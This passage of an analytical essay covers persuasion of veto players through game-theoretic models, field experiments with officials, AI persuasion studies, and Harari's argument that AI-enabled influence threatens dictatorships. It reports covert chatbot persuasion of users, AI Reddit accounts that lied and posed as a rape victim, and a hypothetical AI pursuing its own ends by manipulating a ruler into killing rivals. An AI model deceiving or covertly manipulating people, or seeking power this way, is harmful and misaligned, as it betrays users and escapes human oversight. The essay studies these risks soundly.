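The exponential assumption makes the campaign look easier than it is, because it implies that every official eventually agrees. Some never will, and those who agreed early may change their minds while the campaign is still trying to persuade the others.

### Moving a veto player's position

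Persuasion often shifts what someone wants without winning them over completely. In the earlier example, with veto players at 4, 6 and 9 and the status quo at 2, the player at 4 kept policy from rising above 6. If a campaign persuades this player to move to 5, the limit rises to 8. If it instead persuades the player at 6 to move to 7, the limit stays at 6, because the player at 4 still refuses anything higher.

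Under a sole ruler, policy matches the ruler's position, so persuading the ruler to move from 4 to 5 moves policy from 4 to 5. Moving the binding veto player by the same distance can move policy further. With an agenda setter at 9, policy would rise from just short of 6 to just short of 8. But in gridlock, the same shift may not change policy at all.

A campaign that wants to raise the limit therefore has to know which player sets it. Moving that player past 6 achieves nothing more, because the next player then sets the limit. A campaign that wants to lower the limit has more choice, because policy could go no higher than 4 if any of the three players moved to 3.

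### Persuading with selective evidence

These calculations take the chance of success as given, but economists have also modelled what determines it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a persuader who chooses what evidence to gather but must report the result honestly. The target knows the persuader's motive and draws the correct conclusion from the evidence.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence the judge acquits everyone, and with complete evidence the judge convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30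 who are guilty and 30 who are not, and the judge convicts all 60. A persuader who controls which evidence exists can thus succeed 60 percent of the time with a target who is neither gullible nor misinformed.

Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, apply this idea to a veto player who is unsure which policy would suit him best. If the status quo is 0, he accepts a proposal only if it is no more than twice his expected ideal point. This is the rule for a player who knows his ideal point, with the expected value replacing the known one. It holds exactly when his dislike of a policy grows with the square of its distance from his ideal.

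Suppose his ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the proposer's is 1. His expected ideal point is 0, so he rejects every proposal above the status quo. The proposer then commissions a study that reveals only whether his ideal point is above −1/3. Two times out of three it is, and his expected ideal point rises to 1/3, so he accepts a proposal of 2/3. If the study had revealed his exact ideal point, he would have accepted that proposal only one time in three. The proposer therefore gains by revealing only enough to rule out the worst cases.

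A veto player who already knows which policy he prefers is in a much stronger position. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who does not know what the veto player wants. With the same range of ideal points, the proposer's best strategy is to let him choose any policy from 0 to 1. He picks his ideal point whenever it is positive, and the average policy is 0.25, compared with 0.44 with the uncertain veto player and the selective study. By this reasoning, an official who depends on a lobbyist to learn what a policy would do is easier to persuade than one with independent advisers, whatever the number of veto players.

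### When one person's approval persuades the next

Multiplying probabilities assumes that veto players decide independently, but officials often treat a colleague's approval as evidence. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) analyses a sponsor who needs the approval of a whole committee. At first, nobody knows whether the project would benefit or harm each member. The sponsor can give any member a detailed report, which takes effort to read but shows that member how the project would affect them.

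Suppose a member gains 10 from a good project and loses 10 from a bad one, and that reading the report costs 2. The model then sorts members by how likely they think they are to benefit:

- Below 20 percent, a member rejects the project and will not even read the report.
- From 20 to 50 percent, a member rejects the project unless given the report, and then reads it and decides.
- From 50 to 80 percent, a member would read the report if offered it, but approves the project without it.
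- Above 80 percent, a member approves without reading, even if the report is available.

Suppose a committee has five members, each with a veto and a 40 percent chance of benefiting from the project. If their interests are unrelated, all five would need to read the report. The chance that the project benefits all of them is 1 percent, so no one thinks reading is worth the effort, and the project fails.

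Suppose instead that the members' interests overlap, so that when one benefits, the chance that any other does rises to 60 percent. The sponsor gives the report to one member, who approves the project 40 percent of the time. If that member approves, the other four think they are more likely to gain than to lose, and they approve without reading the report. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. Although all five members hold vetoes, the sponsor succeeds as often as if the first reader had decided alone.

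An additional veto can even help the sponsor. Suppose half of all officials are sceptics, who have an 18 percent chance of benefiting and refuse to read the report, while the other half have a 30 percent chance and will read it. Anything that benefits a sceptic also benefits the others. A sceptic who sees a colleague read the report and approve therefore has a 60 percent chance of benefiting (18 divided by 30), and approves too. A sponsor facing one randomly chosen official succeeds 15 percent of the time. A sponsor facing two succeeds 22.5 percent of the time, because at least one of them is more likely to be willing to read the report. This assumes that two willing readers would also trust each other's judgement.

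A member who would have approved without examining the proposal cannot start a cascade, because that approval gives the others no information. The best person to approach first is the most favourable member whose approval the others would still take seriously. Caillaud and Tirole call this member the informational pivot, who may not be the person whose vote decides the outcome.

The cascade also fails when members' interests conflict. If a project that helps one party usually hurts another, the first party's approval makes the second more suspicious. Cascades are therefore more likely among ministers of the same party or one ruler's advisers than between a government and an opposition that controls the second chamber.

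*Consensus Building* also describes how a sponsor can gain from keeping members unsure about what the others have done. A conference organiser might tell each of two well-known speakers that the other will probably attend, so that both look seriously at the programme. In one version of the committee model, the sponsor sometimes asks both members to approve without giving either the report, and each approves because they believe the other has probably read it. This fails if the members tell each other before the vote whether they have read the report.

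### When the persuader controls all the evidence

In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) let the persuader decide how accurate each voter's evidence will be and assume that reading it takes no effort. Their results show when multiplying probabilities is right and when it is badly wrong.

If five voters have the same beliefs as the judge, each starts with a 30 percent chance of benefiting and approves once that chance reaches 50 percent. When their interests are identical, evidence that convinces one convinces all of them, and the project passes 60 percent of the time. When their interests are unrelated and each voter sees evidence only about their own, the persuader has to convince all five separately, and the chance of success falls to 0.6 to the power 5, or about 8 percent.

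When voters have identical interests but differ in how much proof they require, only the strictest one matters. A voter who needs to be 75 percent sure will approve one bad project for every three good ones. Out of 100 projects, 30 good and 10 bad would pass, so the success rate falls from 60 to 40 percent. Adding four voters who require less proof would not lower it further. Between the two extremes, the persuader gives the strictest voters the most accurate evidence, and sometimes tells them the whole truth, because their approval then does more to persuade everyone else.

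In this model additional voters never help the sponsor, which seems to contradict Caillaud and Tirole. Bardhi and Guo attribute the difference to the effort of reading. The sponsor cannot directly persuade a sceptic who will not read anything, so a colleague who will read is useful. If everyone reads everything, the colleague is only one more person who might refuse. Whether another veto player protects a policy may therefore depend on how closely officials examine it, and they often give minor or technical questions little attention.

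Bardhi and Guo also find that unanimity is a much stronger safeguard than a majority. If a project needs fewer than all the votes, a persuader who can send each voter private advice based on everyone's interests can get it approved almost every time. The persuader nearly always advises more people to approve than the rule requires, so a single vote rarely decides the outcome. In the rare cases where it would, the persuader makes the advice reliable, and those are the only cases a rational voter needs to consider. The result disappears if each voter receives evidence only about their own interests. It also depends on voters reasoning very precisely about when their vote counts, so it is better read as a warning about private, tailored messages than as a forecast.

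Neither model lets voters do their own research, but Akkar (2025) allows this in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*. The committee members all want good policies to pass and bad ones to fail, but some require more proof than others. Akkar proves that letting the most demanding member decide alone passes good policies and stops bad ones at least as well as any other voting rule, and requires no research from the members. The lobbyist supplies convincing evidence because this member would otherwise investigate. When several members vote, one member's research may not affect the outcome, so each has less reason to do any.

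This is a good argument against assuming that more vetoes always make a state harder to mislead. It does not support autocracy, because the result depends on giving the decision to the person who is hardest to convince, and autocrats do not gain power by being hard to convince. Akkar's committee members also agree about which policies are good, unlike real veto players.

### When opponents can answer

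All these results assume a single persuader. In the courtroom example, a defence lawyer who could bring out the whole truth would cut the conviction rate from 60 to 30 percent. If the persuader had to win over five voters with unrelated interests, full disclosure would halve the chance of winning each one, which would cut the chance of winning all five by a factor of 32, from 8 percent to about 0.2 percent. If the five had identical interests, the chance of winning all of them would fall only by half, as it does with one person.

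Theory gives some reason to expect this much disclosure when persuaders want opposite things. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that if one side's gain is always the other's loss, neither can do better than it would if all the facts came out, because the other side can reveal them. In the model in *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023), more information comes out when there are more persuaders or their interests are further apart. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a similar prediction in a laboratory and found that two competing persuaders together revealed more than one did.

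Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, prove that competition does not always work this way and that its effect depends on what evidence each side can produce. For example, if only a company has the data on its product's risks, its critics cannot reveal those risks. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) studies persuaders who each observe a different part of the facts, which is probably closer to most policy disputes than the courtroom example.

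Most of this work has one decision-maker. Caillaud and Tirole left competing sponsors as an open problem in 2007, and *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) still lists competing persuaders as a question for future research. Any claim about how well a cascade survives opposition is therefore an inference.

In the five-member example, an opponent could stop the cascade by convincing just one of the four followers that their interests have less in common with the first reader's than they had thought. If that follower's chance of benefiting fell from 60 to 45 percent, the first reader's approval would no longer be enough. The opponent could also persuade one follower to read the report, which even after the first approval has a 40 percent chance of containing bad news for them. If a sole ruler decides, the opponent has to reach that ruler. In either case the opponent must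 learn of the proposal before the decision, which is difficult if a ruler hears it in a private meeting and signs the order the same day.

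## Evidence on persuading officials and voters

The calculations above used invented chances of persuading each veto player. Researchers have measured real chances in a few field experiments with mayors and state legislators, and in many more experiments with members of the public. Almost all the research on AI has been done with members of the public.

### Mayors who could act largely alone

Brazil's directly elected mayors personally control many local policies. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) used this to test whether information can change what a government does. They studied 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute presentation of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality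 was sending such letters.

About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. In the control group, 32 percent of municipalities used the letters. Attending raised a municipality's chance of using them by 10 percentage points, so for every 100 mayors invited, about four more municipalities adopted the letters.

This evidence is unusually strong because it links a conversation with an official to a policy in operation. But the letters were cheap and simple, and the invitation came from a municipal association that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

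In a separate experiment, researchers asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate the effect of an early childhood programme, then showed some of them the result of a study on such programmes. On average, the officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and they moved further when the study was larger. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

### State legislators and lobbyists

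*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found no effect from lobbyists in four experiments in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in person on some of 16 bills. Legislators publicly backed 13.5 percent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group.

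A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, who backed 26.7 percent of the bills. More than half of that difference arose because the staffer happened to be assigned more popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate the staffer's effect at about 4 percentage points.

In the other three experiments, lobbyists emailed about 200 legislators information on college funding and asked them to post their support on Twitter. No more than 3.4 percent of any group did so, and in the last experiment nobody did. These results are weaker evidence that lobbying fails, because the legislators may not have read the emails and too few posted for the experiments to detect a small effect.

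The experiments also provide little evidence about the legislators who matter most for a veto. One lobbyist needed to contact certain party leaders regardless of the experiment, so the researchers could not assign those leaders at random and left them out. The last experiment also excluded chamber leaders and the heads of key committees.

The difference between the veteran and the staffer suggests that legislators care who is giving them information. Camp and colleagues cite a 2022 study that also suggests this. In that study, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking an aide to dinner, but not by meeting the aide in the capitol. A lobbyist whom legislators distrust may therefore gain little from using AI to write better arguments. Officials might treat an AI system they consult themselves more like the staffer, but this is a guess.

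### AI-written letters to legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators' offices would answer letters written by AI. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers used these to train GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write hundreds more. They sent about 35,000 emails to 7,200 legislators. The reply rate was about 2 percentage points lower for the AI-written letters than for the students' letters, and on three issues there was no difference, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

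The experiment tested imitation more than persuasion, because a reply shows only that an office thought a letter worth answering, not that a legislator changed position. GPT-3 is also many generations old, and current models would probably close the small gap.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI can change the policy position of a serving politician, judge or civil servant. None has tested this on national leaders, who are unlikely to volunteer and too few for a large randomised trial. Any estimate of how well AI could persuade a president or a dictator is therefore extrapolated from evidence on other people.

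### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. The researchers paid British participants to discuss one of ten policy proposals in a text chat, typically for 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. They rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

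| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its replies from about 294 words to 55 and its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

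Giving a busy minister a one-page brief may be closer to the slowed-down version than to the full one. Officials also tend to know their subject, and the AI's lead was somewhat smaller, though still 5.4 points, among participants who were relatively knowledgeable about the issue.

In another of their experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

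When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign for slow legislation such as the Affordable Care Act would therefore have to keep persuading people until the law passed, even if it won them over at the start.

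### AI against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that earlier chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models. In August 2025 they asked participants whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots shifted opinion by about 14 points and an advertisement by 6, but the advertisement figure came from the earlier study because a technical fault blanked out the new video.

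The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. So although the chatbots persuaded more people per encounter, they may not have persuaded more per minute of attention. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, before any effect could fade.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions and donate money. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were not correlated, so an argument that wins people's agreement may not get them to sign.

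### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an unmodified version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

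Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was small but detectable. A single open conversation changed support for the payment by 21 percentage points.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version. Even then, 40 percent never saw an argument about basic income. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Some users also noticed, and on average they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

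Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid participants to use the chatbot often. Both choices should have made persuasion easier. But they also told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it specifically to persuade, so a company willing to accept more risk of exposure might persuade more effectively. The experiment is still the best available guide to how well covert persuasion works through everyday chatbot use, and it suggests that the studies with paid conversations greatly overstate the effect.

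### Whether AI persuasion has affected real politics

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for a visible effect of AI persuasion on the 2026 midterm elections and found none, although one would be expected if AI can out-argue champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races.

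This is fairly weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because an AI-generated advertisement is not a conversation and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more relevant. One campaign reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. A company that sells such chatbots reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, about one per hundred texts, according to OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026).

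Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7 percent reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez and colleagues' experiment, support would change by 21 points among those 17,000 people. That is about 3,600 people, or 0.36 percent of those texted. Even on this generous estimate, the effect could decide a very close race but would be too small to notice in national results.

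Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of that size may be useful to campaigns but would not transform politics.

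One reply is that campaigns have barely tried using AI to persuade voters. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a group aligned with the Democrats used a chatbot to text more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. But such cases are still new, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns as experimenting with the technology to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

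Another reply is that the most effective uses may be hidden, or too dishonest for researchers to test. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have been more persuasive than 98 percent of users, whereas the same model scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test. Some accounts lied, including one that posed as a rape victim. But the forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts did not have to compete for their attention. Linch thinks that, across all kinds of persuasion, current AI is probably between an average person and an average professional.

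Hidden influence doesn't necessarily work. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, but doubts that they changed anyone's mind. Nobody has shown that the accounts affected President Trump's decisions to allow such sales.

On present evidence, the gap between experiments and real politics comes mostly from differences in attention, so the results for voters are a poor guide to officials. A campaign that needs to persuade one official might get a long meeting, as Nvidia's chief executive did, and conditions would then be closer to those in the experiments. But the official would usually know who was asking, while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI.

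### From a changed opinion to a changed policy

The AI experiments measured how long changed opinions last and whether people sign petitions or make small donations, but none measured how officials respond or whether policy changes as a result. If a chatbot persuades voters to support a bill, this can affect policy only if they still support it when the decision comes and care enough to vote or complain about it. Politicians must then notice and decide that ignoring these voters would hurt them politically.

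No experiment has measured whether AI can win over an official who holds a veto, whether that official would then persuade colleagues, or whether the agreement would survive a rival's reply. The mayors in Brazil needed few other people to agree. The legislators in Camp and colleagues' study did need others to agree, but the researchers recorded only the legislators' public support for bills, not whether lobbying changed which bills passed.

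No one has measured how quickly AI-assisted persuasion of officials works, and its chance of success is also unknown. Hjort and colleagues checked for the reminder letters only after 15 to 24 months, so even their study does not show when the mayors made up their minds.

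## Democracies and personalist autocracies as targets for AI-enabled influence

Without measurements of how well AI persuades officials, arguments about which states are easier targets rest on how their institutions work. In the best-known argument of this kind, the historian Yuval Noah Harari contends that dictatorships are more exposed to manipulation by AI than democracies. He makes it in his book *Nexus* (2024) and an article for WIRED.

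### Harari's argument

Harari says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that even if an AI learned to manipulate an American president, it might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In the WIRED article, he asks how such an AI would deal with a Senate filibuster. He argues that in a dictatorship, the AI would have to manipulate only one paranoid person.

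*Nexus* imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at 4 a.m., warns him that his defence minister is planning to kill him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. If the warning is true and the dictator ignores it, he may die. If he always believes the algorithm, it can use him to get rid of anyone who threatens it. Harari compares the dictator to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who moved to Capri in AD 26 and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard and whom he saw.

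In a separate conversation, Harari says such a takeover is far more likely than a robot rebellion. He says the only thing still missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

The AI in this argument pursues its own ends and already advises the ruler. A person or company that used AI to influence a state from outside would first have to get into that position. In either case, the argument assumes four things about the dictatorship:

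- The advice reaches the ruler, and the ruler believes it.
- The ruler can act on it without losing power.
- Officials and soldiers carry out the order.
- Nobody corrects the mistake in time.

It also assumes that the other institutions of a democracy would resist a manipulated leader.

### Reaching a suspicious ruler

Dictators can be very hard to reach. Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that he had no smartphone, and during the pandemic many of his visitors had to quarantine for up to two weeks before meeting him. An outsider with a persuasive chatbot would have to start with the aides who decide which people and papers get through. Any of them can drop the message, and they have good reason to if the ruler might dislike it. But if an aide believes the message and passes it on, the ruler may trust it more than if it came from a lobbyist.

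Paranoia can also make a ruler harder to persuade. In the spring of 1941, Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade, including one from Winston Churchill. He dismissed them partly because he suspected Britain of trying to draw him into the war. A suspicious ruler may readily believe that a minister is plotting and still doubt that a new policy would work. If so, Harari's example is unusually favourable to the AI.

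A ruler's trust in an algorithm should also depend on how often its alarms are right. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that even a very accurate system raises mostly false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system judges 99 percent of people correctly. In a city of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

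The problem is much smaller among a ruler's most senior officials. If ten of the top 100 were plotting, a system with the same accuracy would flag about eleven people and be right about ten of them. The ruler would have good reason to trust it, so anyone who could tamper with it might be able to get a loyal minister killed with a single false alarm.

Real systems may be far less accurate, because autocracies produce poor data. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that local officials hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. A study of Chinese censorship quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) found that AI censors were less accurate where past censorship and repression had been greater, because frightened people reveal less of what they think. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when people showed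 their real views, and more data did not easily solve the problem. Models have improved greatly since then, but they still have to learn from what people are willing to say.

### When allies can remove the ruler

A ruler may lose power by adopting the wrong policy. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that party officials and military officers often see economic liberalisation as a threat because it strengthens business owners and other outsiders who may later demand a share of power. When these insiders are strong, a dictator who liberalises risks a coup. Someone who persuaded him to open the economy could then see him overthrown and the policy reversed.

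Grace Mugabe, the wife of Zimbabwe's president, had better access to him than any outside campaign could expect, but the dismissal she wanted kept her rival out of office for only 18 days. On November 5, 2017, she publicly called for the removal of the vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who was competing with her for the succession. Robert Mugabe, who had held power for 37 years, dismissed him the next day. The army took control on the night of November 14, Mugabe resigned a week later, and Mnangagwa became president on November 24.

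The people who can remove a ruler are also possible targets. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) counts any attempt to change what people think others will do as persuasion, such as convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose five generals want the ruler gone, but each will act only if he expects at least three others to join him. None of them acts while each thinks the rest are loyal. If forged messages convince each of them that the others have agreed, all five may act, although none has changed his opinion of the ruler. Generals who cannot speak freely have few safe ways to check such messages. The ruler can use the same technique to prevent a coup, by convincing each general that the others would report him.

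### Officials who carry out the orders

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI helps autocrats see more but not enforce what they want. Software can identify a protester, but police officers still have to make the arrest, and they can shirk, defect or disobey.

After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who did not cover their hair, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the dress code. The cameras also failed to keep millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived because it had men, some of them from foreign militias, who were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

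Officials can also use a system for their own purposes. During the pandemic, China's leaders adopted a colour code on people's phones to control the disease. The code determined whether a person could travel or enter public places. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly tried to avoid embarrassment by turning some bank customers' codes red so that they could not travel to a protest about their savings.

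AI could make such independence harder. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see everything they do. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa draws on cases from both democracies and autocracies.

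Officials may resist AI systems that monitor them, and this resistance can give them something close to a veto even when they have no formal vote. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026).

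### Mistakes that nobody corrects

The strongest support for Harari is that autocracies often have fewer ways to correct a bad decision. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that every government needs feedback to learn whether its policies work, and that AI can distort this feedback in any regime. If software sends police to the districts with the most past arrests, they will make more arrests there, which makes the software seem right. The people affected can complain, sue or vote against those responsible in a democracy, but they often cannot in an autocracy, where the officials who read the results may also share the software's bias.

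Farrell and colleagues give the example of Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi described as a triumph of data and smart technology. Some officials met their targets by moving villagers into city apartments, where the villagers fell back into poverty. Xi later acknowledged problems with relying on uniform targets, so autocrats do learn, though perhaps late.

In 2022 Farrell and colleagues also doubted that algorithms could do much to change people's political views. Experiments with chatbots have since weakened that claim, but their argument about feedback does not depend on it.

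The career of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko shows how much one person can achieve by persuading a dictator. Lysenko rejected genetics and promised quick improvements in crops. Stalin personally edited the speech in which Lysenko denounced genetics in August 1948, and the state then banned its teaching and drove many geneticists out of their jobs. No veto player could block the ban, which did damage for 16 years. Thousands of scientists abroad and many in the Soviet Union could have explained the error, but contradicting Lysenko had become dangerous. He also won the support of Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, and kept most of his power until Khrushchev was removed by his colleagues in October 1964.

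An AI adviser might tell a ruler what his ministers will not, since it has no career to protect. Whether it would depends on who trained it and who decides what it can report.

### The engineers behind the algorithm

In *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that a ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the people who run the AI. Autocrats often choose loyal officials over competent ones. AI seems to remove this trade-off, because it can watch officials more closely or do their work. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

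These planned systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them. The ruler cannot judge this work and would struggle to replace the people who do it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes chose them. An engineer could adjust which threats a system flags or what information reaches the ruler. In a crisis, engineers who had made a deal with a rival could delay an alert by a few hours or let a camera network fail. Engineers would have more power than the prosecutor in the earlier persuasion model, who chose the evidence but had to report it honestly.

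Russia's government already treats IT specialists carefully. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine, it let them defer conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received waivers. This is good evidence that the regime needs its engineers, but it does not show that they influence its decisions.

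The argument would weaken if AI systems could maintain themselves. Gunitsky spoke to a prominent AI researcher who expects them to do so soon. The ruler would then depend on fewer people and more on the AI, which is what worries Harari.

Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced systems and, as Gunitsky adds, will have to rent them from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the Emirates' new data centre under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company had to shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. A ruler who relied on one of these models to run half his administration would have suddenly lost access to it.

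Rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners are less likely to join a local plot. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor about half a billion dollars to build a foreign battalion. Foreign engineers offer some of the same protection, but they answer to their own employer and government.

Someone trying to influence such a state might therefore do better to approach its AI supplier than its ruler, and could reach several states at once if those states rented the same model. Democracies are exposed in the same way. In April 2026 the White House budget office listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in the US federal government, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration, according to an article by Nathan Sanders and Schneier.

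### How democracies are exposed

Harari is right that a manipulated president would meet resistance, but the resistance may come after the decision or not at all. A president who acts by order does not have to overcome a filibuster, and the emergency tariffs lasted 324 days before the Supreme Court ended them. American presidents can also order the use of nuclear weapons without the agreement of Congress or the defence secretary, so for such decisions a democracy has one veto player. Officers would still have to carry out the order, but no court could reverse it.

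Democratic leaders are also usually easier to reach. They meet lobbyists, donors and journalists, and many carry phones. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The attempt apparently fooled nobody, but the impostor got messages to five senior officials without passing a gatekeeper.

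Having several veto players also makes it easier to block a change than to enact one. A campaign to block a bill leaves less evidence than a campaign for a new law, because bills often fail for ordinary reasons.

Open debate creates another weakness. Farrell and Schneier (2018), in *Information Attacks on Democracies*, distinguish what people broadly agree on from what they dispute. Democracies need agreement about how elections work, who won and which parties exist. They can then benefit from disagreement about taxes or schools, because rival parties look for better answers. Autocracies need everyone to know who is in charge, but they benefit when people are unsure how many others oppose the ruler and whether those opponents would act together.

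The same information can therefore affect the two regimes in opposite ways. Before 2011, Tunisia's government made everyone support it in public, so its opponents did not know how many of them there were. Facebook helped them find out, and protests spread quickly. In a democracy, news that many people dislike the government is routine, but a false story that officials miscounted the votes can do serious harm. Farrell and Schneier's paper *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) adds that attackers can flood public debate until people cannot tell which groups are real, which does little harm to an autocracy.

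*Sociopolitical Risks of AI* warns that AI could also flood government agencies with more input than they can process. The problem predates chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Fake comments came from both sides of the debate, and the commission repealed the rules that December. They made the consultation almost worthless as a measure of public opinion, but probably did not change the decision.

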